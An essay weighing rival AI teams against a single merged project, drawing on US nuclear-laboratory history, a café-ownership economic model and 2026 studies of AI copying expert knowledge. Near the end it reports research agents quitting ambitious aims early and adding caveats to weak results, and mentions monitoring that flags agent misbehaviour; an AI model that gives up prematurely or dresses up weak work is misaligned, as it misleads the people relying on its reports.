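The United States stopped nuclear test explosions with a moratorium in 1992, and the way it became permanent is a problem for anyone who relies on rival teams. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who had done fieldwork at Livermore, tells the story in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. The laboratories had long insisted that they couldn't vouch for ageing weapons without testing them. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer, was the only person at Livermore who disagreed publicly. He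 told Congress that experienced judgement and newly made copies of old weapons would be enough.

In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, invited the laboratory directors to Washington to argue for more nuclear tests. To their dismay, she also invited Kidder and two outside physicists, one of whom had received a security clearance in a single day. By the second afternoon, one of the directors had volunteered that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without testing, provided they received as much money as they had for testing.

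Livermore and Los Alamos competed over designs, but both depended on testing and neither had a reason to question it. The challenge came from one employee and two outsiders, and it succeeded because a minister chose to listen. Teams inside an AI project would also share interests, so they might criticise each other's methods fiercely and still agree that the project must keep going at full speed. Separate companies can share that interest too, so this is a reason for outside review whether AI is developed by one project or by several companies.

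The laboratories received powerful lasers, X-ray machines and supercomputers in place of tests, with a budget that grew from $4.5 billion a year to over $8 billion by 2015. Gusterson (2005) described designers who worried that a new epoxy in an old weapon might stop it from working. Ten years later, designers told him they had great confidence in the stockpile. Their confidence rested partly on their agreement with one another. One retired designer had been less comfortable, and had compared an inexperienced designer using a simulation program to a drunk driver who is sure of his own judgement.

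The National Academies committee shared some of this unease in 2015. It reported that there had been no full design contest since 1992, and that the number of staff with hands-on experience of designing and testing weapons would reach zero "in the next decade or so", or about now. MacKenzie and Spinardi were right, then, about the loss of experienced people. Nobody knows whether the skill has gone too, because the surest way to find out would be to design and explode a new weapon. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie 2023) treats the erosion of tacit knowledge as one of the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

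The United States kept both laboratories, with separate staff and methods, but both lost experience because neither could practise. If an AI project let one team do the large training runs and kept a second team to review them, the reviewers would soon lose their experience for the same reason.

### What a second team would need

One management can easily try many variants of the same approach. According to Scherer, DuPont made 81 related compounds in 1934 in its search for what became nylon, and took five of them further. Trying another compound didn't require overruling anyone at DuPont. But teams that disagree about the whole approach, as people once did over reasoning models, need separate leaders whom the head of the project can't appoint and dismiss at will.

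They also need enough chips of their own to train a large model from start to finish every so often. Senior staff at Los Alamos and Livermore told the National Academies committee that studies on paper are not enough to maintain designers' skills. If its budget covered only small experiments, the second team would end up commenting on large models instead of building them.

Separate tools have the biggest drawback of these conditions, because teams that share software also share each other's repairs. A sensible compromise would be to share most of the code for training models but keep separate tools for checking them. Each team would write its own safety tests and use its own model to mark the answers. A flaw in one team's marking software would then at least not affect the other teams' checks.

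Staff must be able to disagree without ruining their careers. Kidder could contradict his own laboratory in a report to Congress, and the secretary could find him when she wanted another opinion. A project that treated all its work as secret might have no such critic, or one unknown to anyone outside it. It would help if the second team could hire anyone who had fallen out with the first, so that a researcher's career did not depend on a single group of managers.

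The project would also need outsiders, because all its teams would share some blind spots and interests. The National Academies committee warned that a group made up only of insiders can be too close to a technology to notice its subtle weaknesses, and it advised Sandia to use more outside experts. Outsiders reviewing the AI project would have to bring their own tests, because if they relied on the project's software, they would miss whatever it can't detect.

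### Who could close the second team

The head of the project could undo all of this. Internal checks are only policy, as Forethought has pointed out, and policy is easy to reverse. Even a well-meaning head might close the second team if a delayed training run needed its chips. No laboratory today can solve its problems by closing a competitor, which is the main advantage of separate companies over separate teams.

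But internal rivals can become hard to remove. Livermore's main work was nuclear testing, but it survived the end of testing with a larger budget. It had its own site, directors and staff, so it would have been difficult to fold into Los Alamos quietly. An AI project could protect its teams in a similar way by placing them in different cities, under different contractors, with separate budgets set by a legislature. In an international project, different members could host the teams, and each host would have its own reasons to object to a closure. MacAskill's two-thirds rule for major decisions could also cover such closures.

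The government could also pay outside contractors to compete. Scherer mentions that in the 1990s the American military had full-scale prototypes built and compared before it chose its new fighter aircraft. A project that bought its models from two contractors would leave them more of their present independence than one that merged them, although it would still decide who got the next contract.

The drawback of this protection is that a team nobody can close may carry on for years after its ideas have failed. Zollman's models suggest that disagreement should last only long enough to find the better option. A reasonable compromise would be to protect a team for a fixed term, say five years, with a review by outsiders at the end.

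A rival team can survive and still stop competing. By 2015 both American warhead design laboratories still existed, but they had gone 23 years without a full contest. The competition lapsed without anyone abolishing it, because the Defense Department asked for no fundamentally new warheads and, for much of that time, Congress limited work on new designs. A law that guaranteed only buildings and salaries for an AI project's second team would not prevent a similar lapse. The law would also have to require contests at set intervals, in which each team trains a model to completion and outsiders compare the results.

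## Whether AI systems make practical knowledge copyable

The weapons laboratories lost practical skill when their experienced designers retired. An AI system doesn't retire, and its owner can run thousands of copies. If one could learn what the engineer knows about failing runs, a project could assign a copy to every run, and it would matter much less whether she stayed. On this view, a merger would damage practical knowledge for only a few years, and keeping the laboratories apart would protect little of it.

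### Who should own the café

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens Hayek's objection to central control because it can move knowledge that used to stay with the "man on the spot". They use a model of property rights, in which ownership matters because no contract can cover everything that might happen.

One of their examples is a café chain with a headquarters and two local managers. The three first agree on who will own the shops and ovens. Each then decides how much effort to put into things no contract can specify, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat. They then share the proceeds using the Shapley value, a formula that pays each party the average of what it adds to the groups it could join. A manager who owns her café could run it alone if she fell out with headquarters. This raises her share, so she has more reason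 to learn what her customers like.

Let V be the value of a little extra effort by one manager when she and headquarters have only her café to work with. The value rises to λV if headquarters controls both cafés and coordinates them, and falls to αV if she works alone, where λ is at least 1 and α is between 0 and 1. Apart from a term that is the same under both arrangements, her reward for the effort is

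λV/6 if headquarters owns both cafés, and

V/6 + αV/2 if she owns her own.

She therefore has more reason to make the effort under headquarters when

λ > 1 + 3α.

Headquarters always has more reason to invest when it is the owner, so central ownership is better for the whole business if this condition holds, and may be better even if it doesn't.

Suppose that a café is worthless without its manager's knowledge, which she can't pass on. Headquarters gains nothing from owning an oven it can't use without her, while she loses her fallback if she doesn't own it. Local ownership is then always better, however valuable coordination would be. This is Hayek's conclusion, and in the model it depends on the knowledge being impossible to transfer.

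Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI increasingly makes it transferable. Models can read archives, learn from records of skilled people at work, and find patterns that no person could list. Once headquarters can own the knowledge along with the ovens, the original condition applies again. AI also lets headquarters keep track of more cafés at once. If there are N managers and headquarters can follow only K of them, the condition becomes

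λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

For five AI teams, with illustrative values of α, the formula gives the following thresholds for λ.

| What a team's effort is worth without the centre (α) | Centre can follow 2 teams | 4 teams | All 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.25 | 1.63 | 1.30 |
| 0.5 | 4.38 | 2.19 | 1.75 |
| 1.0 | 6.25 | 3.13 | 2.50 |

Today's laboratories work well alone, so they are near the bottom row. Coordination would have to make their efforts two and a half times as valuable to meet the condition, even if the centre could follow all five. Teams that had shared code, data and chips for several years would be nearer the top row, because they could do less without the centre. Centralisation would then look more efficient than it had before the merger, partly because the merger had made the teams dependent on the centre.

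The model leaves out disagreement about what is worth knowing. Everyone in the café chain agrees that local tastes matter, and the only difficulty is getting the information to the right place. But when OpenAI made its early bet on reasoning models, people disagreed about whether the method was worth the effort.

Copyable knowledge can also move away from the centre. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that making headquarters' knowledge easy to transfer could make local ownership practical where it had not been before, although they still expect centralisation to prevail where the parts of a business depend heavily on one another. In AI, anyone who downloads a large developer's open-weight model already gets some of that developer's knowledge.

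### Evidence from shops

The model predicts larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find early signs of all three, mostly in American retailing. In the 1980s the bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and hand out free samples. Walmart linked its shops to head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each one stocked. The four largest retailers' market share rose from under 15 per cent in the 1970s to over 40 per cent. Across industries, firms that invest heavily in information technology have tended to grow larger, mainly in sales rather than staff.

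Nearly all of this happened before the kind of AI the model is about, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say the trends need not predict its effects. Retail concentration has other causes, including the private-equity buyouts they mention. Baking cookies is also the sort of stable, repetitive task that Scott thought fixed routines could handle well. When Anthropic let an AI model make the main decisions for a small online shop, the AI made some comically bad choices and the shop failed to make a profit.

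Several conditions could still favour local decisions. People remain better at some physical and social tasks, and at rare cases with little data, such as unusual scans that an experienced radiologist recognises. Signals take time to travel, so a rover on Mars must act without waiting for instructions from Earth. The law may require a human decision, or people may prefer one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to shrink as AI improves, but they also accept that local decisions may work better in periods of turbulence and innovation. Frontier AI is in such a period now, so their account supports a single AI project less than it supports a single chain of cafés.

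### What a model learned from maths tutors

Researchers can test the narrower question of whether a model can extract tacit knowledge. Cho, Funk and colleagues (2026) did so in *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves*, using expert tutors' replies to young children's maths mistakes. Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their explanations into a three-step framework: work out the type of error, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. Cho and colleagues instead gave 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's reply and an expert's, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked it to write down how the experts decided. It listed about eight steps.

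The researchers then gave the different sets of steps to people who had never tutored maths, about 90 in each group, and asked them to reply to children's mistakes. GPT-4o scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and caring.

| Guidance the novices received | How far they scored below the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Steps from interviews with experts | 0.43 |
| Steps GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations | 0.48 |
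| Steps GPT-4o drew from the conversations | −0.09 (about level) |

The steps drawn from behaviour therefore closed the gap by about half a point more than the steps experts described in interviews. They also did better by a quarter of a point when GPT-4o itself wrote the replies. This resembles Scott's story of the syphilis doctor, except that a model takes the place of the two colleagues who watched him work.

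Whether the model found anything deep is less clear. The novices scored higher than the interview group on caring, but the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. One of the model's steps is to begin by acknowledging the child's effort, which is good advice but already well known. In the tests where GPT-4o wrote the replies, general tips from a college's tutor-training page scored about as well overall as the extracted steps, although the steps did better on usefulness.

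The format may also explain part of the result. When Cho and colleagues made GPT-4o fit what it had learned into three steps, its advantage over the interviews disappeared. The interview framework is mostly lists of options, with encouragement as just one of them, so the study was partly comparing a practical checklist with a classification scheme.

GPT-4o's replies based on the extracted steps scored higher than the experts' own replies. Either the model had improved on the people it learned from, or the scoring favoured a style that experienced tutors don't bother with. Scoring by another company's model gave similar results, and human tutors broadly agreed with GPT-4o's rankings, though less closely on usefulness. The study did not test whether children learned more maths.

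The number of examples the model needed may be the most relevant finding for an AI laboratory. With one to three conversations, the steps it extracted gave unstable results that were no better than the experts' replies, and often worse. A laboratory has many records of engineers fixing ordinary bugs but only a few of very large runs going wrong. Claude 3 Haiku, a much weaker model, gained nothing from the conversations, so extraction may improve as models do.

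### How much of its own research Anthropic has automated

AI researchers now use AI systems for much of their own work, so their laboratories are the most direct place to look for copied skill. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborated on over 90 per cent of the work, but did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

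These are Anthropic's own figures, and they depend on Claude's ratings of Claude. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy whose most detailed level had 378 kinds of task. Claude studied how staff did each kind, and a separate copy judged how automated it was. The exercise itself codified a lot of work, but it could include only work that somebody had written about. Someone with practical knowledge like that of the East German who bartered for spare parts from his Trabant might have left few documents.

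Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that scores on capability tests may not reflect how much research companies have automated, so records from inside a laboratory are useful even when the laboratory has an interest in them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the system with very little explanation, and in about two hours Claude traced the crashes to one obscure debugging setting. Anthropic says this would normally take two or three days. The Hugging Face team needed similar skill to hunt for its duplicated random numbers, and a model that can do such work makes that skill available to every team that uses it.

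Judgement about what to try next is harder to assess. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong direction, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how each session had ended, compared the suggestions with what the researcher had done. It preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 in 51 per cent of cases, and that from the best model of April 2026 in 64 per cent. This shows improvement over five months, but not that the models have better judgement than Anthropic's staff, because Anthropic had chosen moments when the researcher went wrong.

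### One problem with a score and two without

In April 2026 Anthropic set a group of Claude agents to work on how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in safety research. They were scored on how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people chose the problem and the scoring method. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells.

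In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) got a very different result when the agents had no score to improve. They took the research questions from two unpublished conference papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and further computing for experiments. The papers' authors then reviewed the agents' work as if it were a conference submission.

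The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had proposed sensible directions, much like the authors' own, but dismissed them after testing them on tiny or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although they could see how much was left and had never judged the papers good enough in their own reviews.

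The study is small, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models and more papers. They reran one question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and its own software, and saw nearly all of the same failures.

The two experiments are compatible if their results depended on whether the agents had to judge their own success. Anthropic's agents could try an idea, see whether the number rose or fell, and try another. The other two agents had to decide for themselves whether they had answered the question, which was what they did worst. Anthropic lists similar abilities as still mainly human: choosing problems, knowing which results to trust, and recognising a dead end. A research leader who can pick two promising ideas out of ten has this skill, and nobody has shown that a laboratory can copy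 it.

Anthropic replies that most progress doesn't depend on good judgement about methods. It argues that major new ideas are years apart, and that in between researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. If that is right, a single project could copy most of the skill it uses from day to day. It would still need good judgement when a major new idea appeared, and its managers might have had little practice at exercising it.

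### Knowledge that nobody has until someone acts

Some critics think certain judgements will always need a person with something at stake. An essay on the Cosmos Institute blog argues that an AI system can find regularities within the framework people have given it, but that only someone in the situation, who feels its risks and obligations, can notice when the framework no longer fits. A reader replied that predictions about what AI can't do have often proved wrong over the past decade. The reader agreed that AI wouldn't produce a fully planned economy, but thought it could still make society much more centralised.

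The reader is probably right to doubt that judging a risk requires feeling it. But a narrower objection applies whatever AI can feel, which is that some facts don't exist until somebody acts. Before the Guiberts planted their vineyard, no record could have shown how good wine from that land would be, and a model trained on the trade's opinions would have predicted that the attempt would fail. Likewise, perfect copies of every engineer in 2023 would still have disagreed about reasoning models.

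AI could make such attempts easier. Another reader of the essay pointed out that many start-ups come from people whose large employer had everything it needed to pursue their idea, and suggested that AI might help firms judge such ideas internally. This would be valuable in a single project, where a researcher with a rejected idea has nowhere else to take it. But someone would still have to let the AI system argue against the managers' plans and give it the chips to test its objections.

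### New skills and lost favours

Working with AI agents also creates new practical knowledge. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any given time in August 2026. Its monitoring software flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and passed about 50 of the most urgent to people. Those reviewers are presumably learning to recognise kinds of misbehaviour that hardly anyone had seen a year earlier. If each laboratory's agents misbehave differently, this knowledge is as dispersed as older practical knowledge.

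A supporter of copying can reply that agents leave far better records than engineers do, so a model could learn the reviewers' skill from their decisions. But a skill learned on one generation of agents may be out of date by the next, and the people who supervise agents may be losing the older skills they need to do it. Chuma, Otsuka and colleagues (2026) cite two early studies in *Where Polanyi Meets Galois*, which also promotes their own computer-memory design. In one, experienced doctors found fewer precancerous growths in unassisted colonoscopies after a few months of routine AI help. In the other, programmers who learned a new software library with AI understood it less well than those who learned without it.

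One Anthropic employee described work before AI as a gift economy, in which people asked each other for small favours, such as help with a script, and came to know each other's work. Claude is faster and nobody owes it a favour in return, but the employee felt that each request to it was a lost chance to collaborate. Another employee said that on days when everything broke, they realised they had no idea what they had been doing. These are only two people's remarks, but one of the main attractions of a merger is that rival engineers would learn by working side by side, and they would learn less from one another if everyone took their questions to Claude.

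A skill can also be copied without being understood. Chuma and colleagues point out that AI systems can now produce mathematical proofs that software confirms but no person yet understands. The judgement that guided the search for a proof stays in the model's weights, where nobody can read it. A project that relied on such a model could use its skill without being able to teach it to a new engineer or explain to a sceptical minister why a run should stop.

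### A thousand copies of one reviewer

Copying can also reduce variety. Reviewers who share a blind spot add little after the first few, as the earlier calculation showed, and copies of one model are likely to share more blind spots than colleagues do. If a project replaced a hundred engineers with a hundred copies of the best one, its average skill might rise, but it might catch fewer different mistakes.

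The evidence is indirect. Anthropic's engineers missed the bugs behind past failures of its public service, and the company estimates that an automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of them. Claude is a useful reviewer because it misses different things from people. But it now writes over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic adopts, so it is increasingly reviewing its own work, and some of that benefit may disappear.

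The rejected papers suggest that blind spots are only part of the problem. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and those reviewers found many of the faults that the human authors later complained about. The agents responded by adding caveats to weak results when they should have started again. More copies of the reviewer would have produced more correct criticism, but the agents would still have responded badly to it. A second developer's model would not necessarily have helped either, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed in nearly the same ways as Opus 4.8. If the laboratories' models have come to share the same weaknesses, the benefit of keeping the laboratories separate may already be shrinking.

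The best reply to the objection is that copying also makes variety easier to preserve. A single project could train five assistants on the records of the five laboratories it absorbed and keep their habits distinct. It could also preserve the skills of a second team that had no chips to practise with, at least until methods changed. But it might not choose to do so. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite studies in which one strong agent did better than a group of agents, and a manager who looked only at short-term results would probably keep the best assistant and retire the other four.

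### What can already be copied

AI helps most with knowledge that is scattered but recorded. For example, an interpreter might report that a model softens threats when it translates them. An AI system that can read every complaint, log and chat held by five laboratories could find her report even if no employee had time to look for it. It can't copy what she knows if she never mentions the fault to anyone. Laboratories' secrets are different because their owners could always have shared them. A model that has learned a laboratory's methods makes them easier to hand over in a merger, but also easier to steal.

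AI systems are becoming able to copy engineering skill where there are many past cases and a clear sign of success, such as a job that stops crashing. This makes a project less likely to be helpless if its engineers resign, so they lose some of their power to object by leaving. It also weakens the case for merging laboratories, since separate ones can buy or build the same assistants. Nobody has yet shown that AI can copy the judgement to choose a research question or give up on a bad answer. AI also can't copy what people would have learned from attempts that a monopoly prevented.

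The engineer's skill falls partly into each group. If she has stepped in on hundreds of runs and the logs recorded what she saw, a model might well learn what she responds to, even if she is wrong about the wobbling curve. On a run ten times larger than any before it, neither the model nor the engineer would have earlier cases to learn from, but she and four engineers from other laboratories might each worry about something different.
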